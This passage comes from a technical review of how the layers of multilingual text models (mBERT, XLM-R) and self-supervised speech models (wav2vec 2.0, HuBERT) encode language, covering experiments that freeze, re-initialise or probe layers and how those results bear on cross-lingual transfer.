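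This seems to contradict the tagging gains that Gaschi's team achieved, but that team matched each word with its dictionary translation. The token objective of Veitsman and colleagues instead treats all the tokens of a sentence and its translation as matches for one another, so "dog" moves towards "noir" and "dort" as well as "chien". This could easily blur the nouns, adjectives and verbs that a tagger has to tell apart.

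## 2019 to 2026: freezing the lower layers and training only the upper ones

If mBERT's lower layers align the languages and its upper layers do the task, a developer should be able to leave the lower layers unchanged after pre-training and train only the upper ones. Transfer might even improve, because fine-tuning on English could not disturb the alignment in the frozen layers. Wu and Dredze tried this in 2019, two years before Muller and colleagues published their explanation. Freezing some layers raised scores in other languages on some tasks, but freezing nine of the 12 lowered an entity recogniser's scores by 7 points in other languages and about 1 point in English.

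Freezing also saves storage, since a developer with ten tasks can keep one copy of the frozen layers and ten copies of the rest. Many researchers have therefore studied how few layers need training for a task, which is only indirectly related to where a model aligns its languages.

### What each test can show

Freezing, probing and re-initialisation test different things about a layer. The table compares four procedures for a model that learns a task from English labels and is then tested on French.

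| Procedure | If French scores are good | If French scores are poor | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe one frozen layer | The layer represents the property in a similar way in both languages | This probe can't read the property in the same way in both | The model may not use what the probe reads, or the probe may be too simple |
| Freeze the lower layers, train the rest | The lower layers' pre-trained features are good enough for the task and for transfer | The lower layers need to change, or too few layers can learn | The pre-trained upper layers may do the aligning |
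| Re-initialise the upper layers, train everything | Transfer doesn't need what those layers learned in pre-training | Their pre-trained weights help | The old weights may have been a bad starting point, or the labelled data too few to replace them |
| Re-initialise the lower layers, train everything | Fine-tuning can replace what those layers learned | Transfer needs their pre-trained weights | The layers above receive unfamiliar input, so the aligning may happen there |

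Good results with frozen lower layers don't show that those layers align the languages. Suppose a developer freezes Layers 1 to 6, trains Layers 7 to 12 on English, and gets a good French tagger. The hidden states at Layer 6 must contain what the tagger needs. But Layers 7 to 12 started from weights pre-trained on text that included French, so if Layer 8 aligned the languages before fine-tuning, it may well still do so afterwards.

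A stricter test would freeze Layers 1 to 6 and also re-initialise Layers 7 to 12, which would then act as a six-layer probe. Only the frozen layers would have learned anything from French, so good French results would have to come from similarities already present at Layer 6.

The simplest version freezes the whole model and trains only a linear classifier. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) compares this with full fine-tuning in a small Transformer pre-trained on two artificial languages. The classifier learns from one language and is applied unchanged to the other, and then the languages are swapped. The paper describes the frozen condition as testing whether a property is accessible "in compatible directions across the two languages" before fine-tuning changes the model. Having compatible directions is a stricter requirement than having a high CKA score.

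### Freezing mBERT from the bottom up

Wu and Dredze fine-tuned mBERT on English for five tasks, including sorting news stories into four topics. They froze either the embeddings alone or the embeddings and the first three, six or nine Transformer layers. They also tried freezing all of mBERT and training a two-layer LSTM (a recurrent network) on a learned weighted sum of Layers 0 to 12.

Each cell below gives the English score, then the average over the other languages (seven for topics, 14 for inference, four for entities, 14 for tagging and 30 for parsing).

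| Frozen | Topics | Inference | Entities | Tagging | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2 / 71.6 | 82.1 / 65.2 | 92.0 / 68.5 | 97.1 / 84.3 | 81.3 / 53.3 |
| Embeddings | 93.5 / 72.7 | 81.8 / 65.2 | 91.7 / 70.0 | 97.0 / 83.7 | 81.3 / 53.9 |
| Embeddings and Layers 1–3 | 93.4 / 72.4 | 81.9 / 65.0 | 91.9 / 70.0 | 96.9 / 84.4 | 81.3 / 54.7 |
| Embeddings and Layers 1–6 | 94.4 / 75.0 | 82.0 / 66.1 | 91.7 / 68.8 | 96.6 / 84.3 | 80.3 / 53.8 |
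| Embeddings and Layers 1–9 | 93.6 / 74.8 | 79.4 / 64.3 | 90.7 / 61.4 | 96.1 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 47.8 |
| All of mBERT, with an LSTM on top | 86.1 / 59.2 | 78.2 / 62.0 | 91.6 / 65.6 | 96.7 / 82.3 | 77.5 / 51.3 |

Wu and Dredze conclude that freezing the bottom layers generally improves performance on all five tasks. The gains were largest with six frozen layers for the two tasks that classify whole texts, and with three for the word-level tasks. In other languages, the best result beats full fine-tuning by 3.4 points for topic classification, about 1.5 for entity recognition and parsing, 0.9 for inference, and only 0.1 for part-of-speech tagging.

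The gain for topics is also the least reliable. With only the embeddings frozen, accuracy was 73.8% in Russian and 49.2% in Japanese. When Layers 1 to 3 were frozen too, accuracy fell to 59.9% in Russian and rose to 70.6% in Japanese. Such large changes in opposite directions would be odd if freezing simply protected the alignment. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of them.

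For entities, freezing the embeddings alone gives the full gain, and also freezing Layers 1 to 3 adds nothing on average. So the benefit may have little to do with protecting those layers. Perhaps fine-tuning mostly changes the vectors of word pieces that occur in the English examples, while other pieces keep their old vectors. The layers above would then learn to work with embeddings that no longer match those of the other languages.

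Freezing nine layers hurts the word-level tasks most. Entity recognition loses 1.3 points in English but 11.6 in Chinese and 9.9 in German. Even though the LSTM uses a completely frozen mBERT, it does better than this version on entity recognition and parsing, both in English and on average in the other languages. The LSTM can draw on any layer, whereas the three trainable Transformer layers receive only the output of Layer 9. Some information useful for labelling words may therefore be easier to reach below Layer 9.

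This result is compatible with Muller's finding that Layers 9 to 12 can start from random weights with little loss of performance on French, because all the layers could adapt to the task in that experiment. Together, the results suggest that the top layers' pre-trained weights are replaceable, but that training only the top layers isn't always enough.

Such losses barely show in English scores. For entities, the scores in the first four rows of the table differ by only 0.3 points in English, but by 1.5 in the other languages. A developer without labels in other languages has to use English results alone to choose how many layers to freeze.

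### How few layers a task needs

Lee, Tang and Lin (2019), in *What Would Elsa Do?*, asked how many of the last layers need training when a model works in a single language. They used English BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT pre-trained for longer on more data, each in a 12-layer and a 24-layer size. They froze the embeddings and at least the lower half of the layers, then increased the number of frozen layers one at a time. These are averages over five runs for the 12-layer BERT:

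| Task | All layers trained | Last 3 layers trained | Only output layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 92.7 | 90.8 | 84.9 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 88.8 | 88.0 | 78.1 |
| Inference, large dataset (MNLI) | 84.2 | 82.0 | 56.4 |
| Inference, small dataset (RTE) | 67.6 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 58.3 | 47.5 | 29.4 |

Lee and his co-authors looked for the smallest number of trained layers that kept 90% of the full model's score on every task except CoLA, which they treated as an outlier. BERT needed three of its 12 layers and RoBERTa needed five. The 24-layer versions needed six and seven, respectively. The rule of thumb that training about a quarter of the layers is enough comes from these results.

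The 90% threshold is more lenient than it sounds because it ignores the score that guessing would get. On the small inference dataset, the model with three trained layers scores 62.3, which is 92% of the full model's 67.6. But there are two possible answers, so guessing gets about 50%, and the model keeps only 70% of the full model's advantage over guessing. On CoLA, the excluded task, it keeps 81% of the full model's score.

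The results from training only the output layer probably understate how useful the frozen features are. Lee and colleagues reused the settings that worked best for the full model, including learning rates of at most 0.00005. Rates this small suit weights that are already nearly right, but an output layer starts from random weights. Wu and Dredze trained their LSTM with a learning rate of 0.001, at least 20 times higher.

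On film reviews, both 24-layer models did slightly better with 12 to 16 layers frozen than with none. So freezing can help even when no second language is involved, perhaps because a model with fewer trainable weights overfits less. Wu and Dredze's gains could also come from reduced overfitting rather than from protecting the alignment. To tell these explanations apart, one could check whether freezing helps more in French than on an unfamiliar kind of English text, as Muller's team did for re-initialisation.

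In a later draft of *What Would Elsa Do?*, Lee, Tang and colleagues repeated the test on XLM-R, training and testing entity recognisers separately in English, Spanish, Dutch and German. Training only the last four of the 12 layers, instead of all of them, lowered the F1 score from 0.91 to 0.87 in English and from 0.82 to 0.79 in German. On average across the four languages, the model kept 96% of the F1 score it reached with all layers trained. With only the output layer trained, F1 was 0.06 or 0.07 in every language.

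Freezing layers can hurt zero-shot transfer more than it hurts performance in the training language. With nine layers frozen, Wu and Dredze's entity recogniser kept 99% of its English score but only 90% of its average score in other languages. So the number of trained layers that is enough when training and testing in one language may be too small for transfer.

### Which layers fine-tuning changes

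Ordinary fine-tuning may also change earlier layers, even if the task can be learned in the last few. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) compared the 12-layer English BERT before and after fine-tuning on three tasks: natural language inference, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and dependency parsing.

They first repeated the edge-probing tests of Tenney and colleagues on the fine-tuned models. Most scores changed little. The largest drop was 2.9 points, for semantic roles after fine-tuning on question answering. By comparison, a BERT with random weights scored 6 to 41 points below the pre-trained one, depending on the probing task. Fine-tuning on parsing raised the score for constituents by 4.35 points. The models therefore kept most of the linguistic information from pre-training, whether or not they used it for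 their new task.

A probe only detects changes in the property it was trained on. To measure change more broadly, Merchant and colleagues used representational similarity analysis. For 5,000 tokens in context, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of hidden states at a given layer, once in the original model and once in the fine-tuned one, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 means fine-tuning left the arrangement of the tokens unchanged. Like CKA, the measure ignores rotations.

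Fine-tuning changed the layers near the input very little, and most of the change was near the output. How far down the change reached depended on the task. After fine-tuning on inference, Layer 11 still had a correlation of 0.84 with the original. The question-answering model stayed close to the original up to about Layer 8 and then diverged sharply, while the parser began to diverge around Layers 5 and 6. Merchant and colleagues note that the lower layers may have changed less partly because gradients can shrink on their way down, which gives those layers smaller updates.

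To find out which changes were necessary, they froze a growing number of layers during fine-tuning:

- Inference accuracy did not fall significantly until the last two layers were frozen too.
- Question answering got significantly worse once only three layers or fewer could change.
- Parsing lost accuracy sooner than either.

The parsing result is surprising because probes can recover much of a sentence's grammar from a frozen BERT. Merchant and colleagues suggest that building a full parse tree may take additional layers. A probe that labels the link between two given words doesn't have to identify which words are linked, so it can score highly even if a parser needs deeper changes to the model. Wu and Dredze's English parsing scores fit this explanation, falling by 1.0 point with six layers frozen and by 4.7 with nine.

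In another experiment, Merchant and colleagues removed the upper layers and fine-tuned the rest. The first three layers were enough for inference accuracy comparable to the full model's, and the first five were enough for question answering. So a model can learn inference by changing its last few layers while the rest stay frozen, or by using its first three layers alone. This suggests that layers that fine-tuning changes less may also be able to do the task.

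Fine-tuning also changed the representations of Wikipedia sentences less than those of sentences from the task's own dataset. Merchant and colleagues studied only English. But if fine-tuning a multilingual model on English similarly changes its representations of other languages less, it would move English vectors further than French ones and so separate the languages. That could contribute to the loss of word alignment that Gaschi's team found in mBERT's last layer after fine-tuning on tagging.

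### Random upper layers and small datasets

If fine-tuning has to change the upper layers anyway, their pre-trained weights may not be the best starting point. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* tested this on the 24-layer English BERT by re-initialising between one and six of the top layers. It chose the number of layers for each task by validation score and averaged the results over 20 runs. The table compares fine-tuning for the usual three passes through the data with longer training. The middle two datasets were cut to 1,000 examples.

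| Task | Usual length, pre-trained | Usual length, top random | Longer, pre-trained | Longer, top random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (RTE) | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 73.1 |
| Inference (MNLI, 1,000 examples) | 52.2 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 68.8 |
| Paraphrases (1,000 examples) | 80.5 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 63.0 | 63.9 | 62.4 | 61.9 |

On the 1,000 MNLI examples, starting the upper layers from random weights improved accuracy by 14.2 points after the usual three passes (96 steps), but by only 1.3 points after longer training (200 to 3,200 steps). Much of the benefit therefore came from learning faster. Fine-tuning also moved the upper layers' weights less far from their starting values when those values were random.

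All of these tests are in English, and on most of them randomly initialized upper layers do at least as well as pre-trained ones. So Muller's similar result for mBERT doesn't necessarily mean that its upper layers were language-agnostic.

This result can be reconciled with Tamkin and colleagues' finding that pre-trained middle and upper layers matter more when data are scarce, if the very top layers are over-specialised while the ones below them are useful. The two experiments replaced different numbers of layers. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* replaced at most a quarter of the layers in its main comparison, and found that the benefit levelled off or declined as more were re-initialised.

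Tamkin's team also re-initialised BERT's 12 layers one at a time. This made little difference on three English tasks, except for Layer 1 on CoLA. They suggest that neighbouring layers hold overlapping information, or that the layers on either side help the re-initialised layer learn a useful function.

### Realigning one half of the model

The experiments so far freeze layers while the model learns a task. Bakos, Gaschi and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGNFREEZE*, instead froze them during realignment, the extra training on translated sentences. Realignment sometimes harms transfer, and they suspected that it overwrites other useful information. To find out where, they proceeded as follows:

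1. Freeze either the lower or the upper half of the model's layers.
2. Realign the other half using translated sentences.
3. Unfreeze everything and fine-tune the whole model on an English task.
4. Test it in other languages.

For a word with vector h, realignment tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/T) / Σ exp(sim(h, h′)/T) ]

Here h⁺ is the vector of the word's translation, sim is a similarity score, and the sum runs over all the other words in the batch, including the translation. The temperature, T, is 0.1. Suppose "dog" has a similarity of 0.8 to "chien", 0.7 to "chat" (cat) and 0.3 to "noir". The three terms are e⁸, e⁷ and e³, or about 2,981, 1,097 and 20, so "chien" has a share of 73%. At a temperature of 1, its share would be 40%. The low temperature makes the result depend mainly on the words most similar to "dog", so training focuses on separating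 "chien" from "chat".

The experiments covered mBERT, distilmBERT and XLM-R Base. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging and named entity recognition in 34 languages, natural language inference in 12, and question answering in 11. The table shows average scores over the target languages for the two larger models, mBERT and XLM-R Base, with word pairs taken from bilingual dictionaries.

| Model and realigned layers | Tagging | Entities | Inference | Question answering |
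|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, none | 77.0 | 85.7 | 66.3 | 57.1 |
| mBERT, all | 79.6 | 86.4 | 67.4 | 52.9 |
| mBERT, upper half | 79.2 | 86.7 | 67.7 | 55.3 |
| mBERT, lower half | 79.3 | 86.5 | 67.5 | 53.7 |
| XLM-R, none | 80.9 | 84.9 | 73.9 | 61.2 |
| XLM-R, all | 81.3 | 85.3 | 73.2 | 59.4 |
| XLM-R, upper half | 81.7 | 84.8 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| XLM-R, lower half | 80.9 | 84.9 | 72.9 | 58.0 |

Overall, the lower half is the better one to leave alone. The clearest case is tagging with XLM-R. Realigning only the upper half improved accuracy by more than one standard deviation in 18 of the 34 languages and lowered it by that much in none. Realigning only the lower half improved it in four and lowered it in seven. Over all 273 combinations of model, task and language, the results were:

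| Realigned layers | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| All | 125 | 64 |
| Upper half | 135 | 43 |
| Lower half | 115 | 73 |

One standard deviation is a low threshold, because even if realignment had no effect, two averages of five runs would differ by that much in roughly one comparison in ten, or about 30 of the 273. The advantage of the upper half is probably real but modest, and it disappears in some cases. For distilmBERT, average tagging accuracy was 73.8% without realignment, 77.6% with full realignment, 77.4% with only the lower half realigned and 76.2% with only the upper half realigned.

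The averages can also be misleading. Full realignment raised mBERT's average score for entities by 0.7 points, but the score fell clearly in 19 languages and rose clearly in only four, so large gains in a few languages must account for the rise.

Bakos and colleagues conclude that realignment affects the whole model but can do the most damage in the lower layers, where it may overwrite basic information about words that tagging depends on. Another explanation is that the lower layers of XLM-R may already align the languages well enough that further training adds little and can only disturb them. That would fit "first align, then predict", but the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Freezing the upper half also forces all the realignment into the lower half, which may change those layers more than full realignment does.

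The tagging scores for mBERT suggest that either half of the model can learn most of the useful alignment. Accuracy rose from 77.0% to 79.2% when only the upper half was realigned and to 79.3% when only the lower half was, almost as much as with full realignment. This is evidence against a 2023 suggestion by Gaschi's team that realignment might affect only the upper layers. It also means that layers that can learn alignment through extra training weren't necessarily doing the aligning before.

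### Choosing layers in recent work

Some developers now routinely freeze lower layers. *Boosting Accuracy and Interpretability in Multilingual Hate Speech Detection Through Layer Freezing* (2026) freezes the first eight of 12 layers in models that include mBERT and XLM-R and trains the last four, calling this a standard way to retain general linguistic features. Wu and Dredze's results suggest that this is reasonable for classifying whole texts but riskier for labelling words in other languages.

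*When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a case in which fully fine-tuning XLM-R to recognise euphemisms, such as "passed away" for "died", gave worse results than keeping the model frozen. For one group of expressions, fine-tuning on English raised F1 on English from the frozen baseline's 0.71 to 0.85, but lowered F1 on Turkish from 0.72 to 0.68. The paper suggests that fine-tuning emphasises features specific to English. The comparison supports this explanation only if the frozen baseline also learned from English labels, because a baseline trained on Turkish would have an advantage unrelated to freezing.

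In other kinds of models, the best layers to train are not always the top ones. *Few-Shot Spoken Language Understanding via Joint Speech-Text Models* (Chien, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) improved transfer from written to spoken input by freezing the bottom layers of models trained on both speech and text. But in the generative model Gemma-7B, *CCL-XCoT* (2025) reduced false statements in Chinese, Malay and Tamil most when it trained only Layers 10 to 20 of 28.

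For speech recognition, the lower layers may not need multilingual pre-training. *Data Scale, Not Latency, Shapes Cross-Lingual Encoder Transfer in Streaming ASR* (2026) replaced the lower 12 of 24 encoder layers in a multilingual model with layers from an English one. After fine-tuning on 100 hours of labelled speech in the target language, the modified model was as accurate as the original. mBERT, by contrast, loses much of its transfer without multilingual training in its lower layers. In the speech model, fine-tuning could repair a mismatch that would have shown up in zero-shot transfer.

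## 2021 to 2026: what the layers of speech models encode

A text model receives input already divided into tokens, but a speech model has to find sounds and words in a continuous signal. This makes speech models a good place to look for a sequence of stages. The first detailed study of wav2vec 2.0's layers found that they encode sound first, then words, then meaning, and that representations near the top become more similar to the input again. Later experiments traced this return to what the model is trained to predict. They also found little separation between the layers that encode a word's form, grammar and meaning.

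### A target from the bottom of the stack

The convolutional encoder of wav2vec 2.0 has seven blocks. The first moves along the waveform five measurements at a time, and each of the other six moves two steps at a time along the output of the block below. The encoder therefore produces one frame for every 5 × 2⁶ = 320 measurements, which is 20 milliseconds of audio. Each frame covers 25 milliseconds, so neighbouring frames overlap by 5 milliseconds. A spoken "dog" that lasts 300 milliseconds becomes about 15 frames.

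Baevski and colleagues give the Transformer a masked copy of these frames, in which one learned vector replaces every hidden frame, and give the codebooks an unmasked copy. The codebooks turn each frame into the sound unit that the model must identify. The correct answer for a masked frame therefore comes from Layer 0 and describes only 25 milliseconds of sound. The middle layers may have to identify the spoken word to find this answer, but the last layer must still output something close to a short stretch of audio. BERT's last layers similarly return to encoding the individual token.

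### Comparing a layer with sounds, labels and meanings

Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-Wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, ran English audiobooks through wav2vec 2.0. They knew when each word and each phone began and ended. (A phone is a single speech sound, such as the first sound of "dog".) For each word, they averaged the hidden states of all its frames. For each phone, they averaged only the middle third, because neighbouring sounds blend into each other at the edges. They then compared every layer with four descriptions of the same audio:

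| Information | Description | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Energy in 80 frequency bands, frame by frame | Canonical correlation |
| Phones | One of 39 labels | Mutual information |
| Word identity | One of 500 labels | Mutual information |
| Word meaning | The written word's GloVe vector | Canonical correlation |

GloVe is a set of word vectors learned from text, in which words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors.

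Singh and colleagues used canonical correlation to compare languages inside mBERT. Here it compares hidden states with something outside the model. It finds weighted sums of the numbers on each side that rise and fall together as closely as possible. The highest possible score is 1.

Labels are categories, so Pasad's team used mutual information for them. They sorted the hidden states into clusters of similar vectors, 500 for phones and 5,000 for words. Mutual information then measures how much a hidden state's cluster reveals about its label:

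MI = Σ p(c, y) log [ p(c, y) / (p(c) p(y)) ]

Here c is a cluster, y is a label and p is a share of the examples. With two equally common phones and two clusters, the score is log 2, or 0.69, if each cluster contains only one of the phones. It is 0.37 if each cluster is a 90–10 mixture, and 0 if both are half and half. The maximum is about 3.6 for 39 phones and 6.2 for 500 words.

Both measures use only the frames of the word or phone. Pasad and colleagues point out that self-attention can spread information about a word to other parts of the recording. The score would then fall even though the layer still contained the information.

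### The middle layers and the return

These are the layers where each kind of information was strongest:

| Information | 12-layer model | 24-layer model trained on 60,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Last convolutional and first Transformer layers | Last convolutional and first Transformer layers |
| Phones | 6–7 | 11 and 18–19 |
| Word identity | Similar to phones | 12–18 |
| Word meaning | 7–8 | 14–16 |

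Pasad and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which the layers encode sound first, then phones, word identity and meaning, and then the same steps in reverse. But in the 12-layer model, the peaks for phones, words and meaning all lie within Layers 6 to 8, so the evidence for three separate stages is weak.

The 24-layer model spreads these kinds of information out more. Its phone information dips around Layers 13 to 17, where word information is strong and meaning information peaks. Pasad's team suggests that these layers draw most heavily on context and retain less detail about individual sounds. A 24-layer model trained on only 960 hours had no such dip, so the team attributes the dip to the extra training data rather than the model's size.

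A high correlation with GloVe doesn't prove that a layer encodes meaning, because a layer that only identifies words could also predict their GloVe vectors. A second test is harder to pass by only identifying words. The team averaged each word's hidden states over all its occurrences, then checked whether words that people judge similar in meaning had similar vectors. On 11 benchmarks, the best layer of the 24-layer model, Layer 15, matched human judgments better than similarity of spelling or pronunciation did, but worse than GloVe and a speech model trained specifically to capture meaning.

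Each layer's similarity to Layer 0 falls towards the middle of the stack and then rises again as the layers return towards the input, although at least one of the last two layers usually breaks this trend. The irregularity disappeared when the team masked parts of the audio, as in training, and analysed only the masked frames. The last two layers then also contained more information about phones and words. The training loss applies only to masked frames, so tests on unmasked audio probably understate what the last two layers can encode.

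### Starting the top layers afresh

Fine-tuning for speech recognition changed the upper layers most. They moved further away from the input instead of becoming more like it again. In the 24-layer model, word information increased in Layers 19 to 24.

This suggested that the pre-trained weights of the last layers were a poor starting point for speech recognition. To test this, Pasad and colleagues re-initialised the top layers of the 12-layer model before fine-tuning it. They used separate development recordings to choose how many layers to re-initialise. The table gives word error rates, which count wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. The harder recordings come from a part of the dataset where recognition is less accurate.

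| Labelled speech | Layers re-initialised | Errors, clear recordings | Errors, harder recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Top 3 | 49.0 → 44.1 | 56.7 → 51.8 |
| 1 hour | Top 1 | 20.3 → 19.8 | 29.8 → 29.3 |
| 10 hours | Top 1 | 11.3 → 10.9 | 20.6 → 19.4 |

The gain is largest with ten minutes of labelled speech, even though the new layers then have the fewest examples to learn from. This suggests that the old weights are harmful, not just useless, probably because they are suited to reproducing sound and a little fine-tuning can't change them enough, whereas ten hours of labelled speech can. Re-initialising BERT's top layers also helped most when fine-tuning was short. The paper doesn't report variation between runs, so the improvements of half a point or less could be chance.

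These results don't show that the upper layers are unimportant. The re-initialised model still has 12 layers, and fine-tuning trains the new ones for the task. Showing that they are unnecessary would require removing them and finding that errors don't rise. The experiment also doesn't test what the upper layers contribute during pre-training, when the training signal reaches the middle layers through them. And since the model is fine-tuned and tested in English, the result doesn't directly show whether upper layers are language-agnostic, which Muller's team inferred from a similar procedure.

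Developers also seem limited in how much of the stack they can replace. *Windowed SummaryMixing* (2026) replaced the attention parts of layers in two 24-layer speech models with new ones, then fine-tuned the models on small amounts of Hindi and Mexican Spanish. Errors rose when it replaced these parts in more than two layers. But the new parts were designed differently, so the loss of pre-trained weights may not be the only reason.

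### What the model has to predict

*Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) extended the comparison to 11 models. The first study had computed its canonical correlations on the same data it used to find the weighted sums. The new study computed them on held-out data and found similar trends. In a model with random weights, the representations changed little from layer to layer, so the hierarchy comes from training rather than the architecture.

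The models fell into two broad groups. In those trained to recover the output of the convolutional encoder, such as wav2vec 2.0, phone and word information peaked in the middle layers, and the representations in the last layers became much more like the input again. In models such as HuBERT, this information peaked in higher layers, and the return towards the input was weaker.

HuBERT has nearly the same architecture as wav2vec 2.0 but is trained in two rounds. In the first, a model learns to predict the cluster numbers of masked frames, with clusters based on each frame's short-term sound features. In the second, a new model starts from random weights and learns to predict clusters of the first model's hidden states at Layer 6. The public version of HuBERT is the second model.

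HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 therefore differ in both their targets and their loss functions. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, separated the two. Both models make this quantity as small as possible:

−log [ exp(sim(x, e)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(x, e′)/τ) ]

Here x is the model's output for a masked frame, e is the vector of the correct cluster or sound unit, sim is cosine similarity and τ is a fixed temperature. The sum runs over all clusters in HuBERT, but only over the correct unit and its 100 distractors in wav2vec 2.0. Huo and Dunbar trained HuBERT for two rounds with each version of the sum.

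The choice of sum made no comparable difference, but the round did:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Peak for word identity | Layers 6–7, about 0.60 | Layer 9, about 0.66 |
| Phone information above Layer 9 | Falls sharply | No sharp fall |
| Speaker information in the last layers | At its highest | Falls |

The scores are canonical correlations. Training wav2vec 2.0 for as many steps as both HuBERT rounds together still gave the first-round pattern, so extra training doesn't explain the difference. The number of clusters might explain some of it, because it rose from 100 to 500 between the rounds. But a third round, again with 500 clusters, raised word information further.

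In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026), Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues found the same shift using probes. After 250,000 training steps, the probes identified phones best at Layer 5 in first-round HuBERT and at Layer 9 in second-round HuBERT. In wav2vec 2.0, the peak reached Layers 7 and 8 early in training and stayed there. The probe's F1 at the end of training was 0.83 at Layer 8 and 0.69 at Layer 12.

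Even a subtle change to a speech model's training targets can affect how accurately probes identify phones from its layers. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*, studied S-JEPA, a speech model that predicts a probability for each of 100 clusters. They kept the most likely cluster and all the probability values in the targets, but shuffled which other clusters received the remaining values. Phone probes were between 0.12 and 1.55 percentage points more accurate on models trained with the original targets. The models were small and trained on 20 hours of speech, and the effect varied a lot between the three training runs.

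These results refine an earlier conclusion from *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chung, Belinkov and Glass, 2020) that a speech model's training objective affects its representations more than its architecture does. At least in HuBERT-like models, the important part of the objective seems to be the target. The last layers prepare an output that matches the target, so that output resembles raw sound only if the target does.

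The layer profile is useful for choosing which layer to build on. In the 2022 comparison, Pasad and colleagues trained small task models on single frozen layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. A layer's word score predicted how well the task models trained on it performed, with an average rank correlation of 0.90. The team also trained models that could mix all layers, but the learned mixing weights predicted single-layer performance less well, with a correlation of 0.66. The centre of gravity in the BERT studies uses weights of this kind, which is another reason to treat it with caution.

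### Word form, grammar and meaning

Tests for phones and word labels don't show whether grammar and meaning have layers of their own. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (Pasad, Chien and colleagues, 2023) compared the representations in ten models with vectors for pronunciation, parts of speech and broad categories of meaning. The part-of-speech vector for "light", for instance, gives the proportions in which the word occurs as a noun, an adjective and so on.

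Pronunciation peaked in lower layers than grammar or meaning, but in the 12-layer models the same middle layers were best for both grammar and meaning. The authors contrast this with BERT, where different linguistic features peak at different layers. They suggest that a speech model uses most of its layers to work out the sounds, which leaves fewer for finer distinctions. The contrast may be smaller than they suggest, since later work on BERT also found no clear border between grammar and meaning.

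The layer at which meaning appears also depends on how the researcher defines and measures meaning. For the 24-layer wav2vec 2.0 trained on 60,000 hours, the 2023 study found the highest correlations at Layers 8 to 11, whereas the 2021 comparison with GloVe had placed meaning at Layers 14 to 16. GloVe separates "father" from "government", while the 2023 vectors put "family" close to "government" because both are groups.

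de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, made the most detailed comparison, covering nine kinds of structure in six 12-layer models that they trained on 831 hours of Dutch. In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, sound, phones and syllables peaked one after another. Word form, meaning and grammar then mostly peaked together at Layer 7. The researchers suggest that the order may mainly reflect how long a stretch of speech each kind of structure covers. A syllable is longer than a phone, but a word's form, meaning and part of speech all belong to the same stretch.

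Second-round HuBERT partly reversed the order. Meaning and grammar peaked in lower layers than phones, syllables and word form, which stayed strong to the end. This fits the idea that the last layers follow the training target, since the clusters it was trained to predict came from a layer that represented phones and syllables best. The result conflicts with the 2023 finding that pronunciation peaks lowest in every model, HuBERT included. The two studies used different languages, measures and lengths of training, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.

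### Pronunciation against meaning

Finding the layer where meaning peaks doesn't show how much of the representation meaning accounts for. *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (Choi, Pasad and colleagues, 2024) compares near-homophones, such as "dog" and "dig", with synonyms, such as "dog" and "puppy". It counts two words as near-homophones if changing at most 40% of the phones turns one into the other. "Dog" and "dig" differ in one phone out of three, or 33%.

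The researchers ran each word through the model on its own and averaged its frames. They then computed the cosine similarity of each pair and subtracted the average for random pairs. Synonyms were more similar than random pairs, but near-homophones were even more similar, in every layer of all six models. The layers that encoded pronunciation best also encoded meaning best.

Two choices may have lowered the scores for synonyms. The model was given each word without the rest of the sentence, so it had no context to identify the intended sense. The list of synonyms also covered every sense, so "study" was paired with "take" as well as "learn".

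Cosine similarity can also hide information that a probe would find. Suppose the first two numbers of a hidden state describe sound and the third describes meaning:

| Word | Hidden state | Similarity to "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| dig | (3, 1, 0) | 0.9 |
| puppy | (0, 3, 1) | 0.1 |

"Dog" and "puppy" have the same third number, which represents meaning, and a linear probe could read it. But the numbers for sound are larger and dominate the similarity score. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) raise this objection to the 2024 result. They also note that a word probe may succeed just by recognising a sequence of sounds.

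To test for that, they subtracted, roughly speaking, the average hidden state for each phone from the hidden states of its frames. They then trained a linear probe to identify which of more than 8,000 words a single frame came from. Accuracy still peaked at just over 90%, in Layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0 and Layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT. When they removed sequences of three phones instead, accuracy on longer words dropped substantially, but in those layers it stayed well above what guessing from the three phones would achieve.

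The removal was incomplete, since a probe could still identify 27 to 28% of phones in those layers, compared with 11.6% for always guessing the most common phone. The hidden states might also encode sequences longer than three phones. Still, the result suggests that the models represent words as units to some extent. Huo and Dunbar acknowledge that it doesn't show that the models represent what the words mean.

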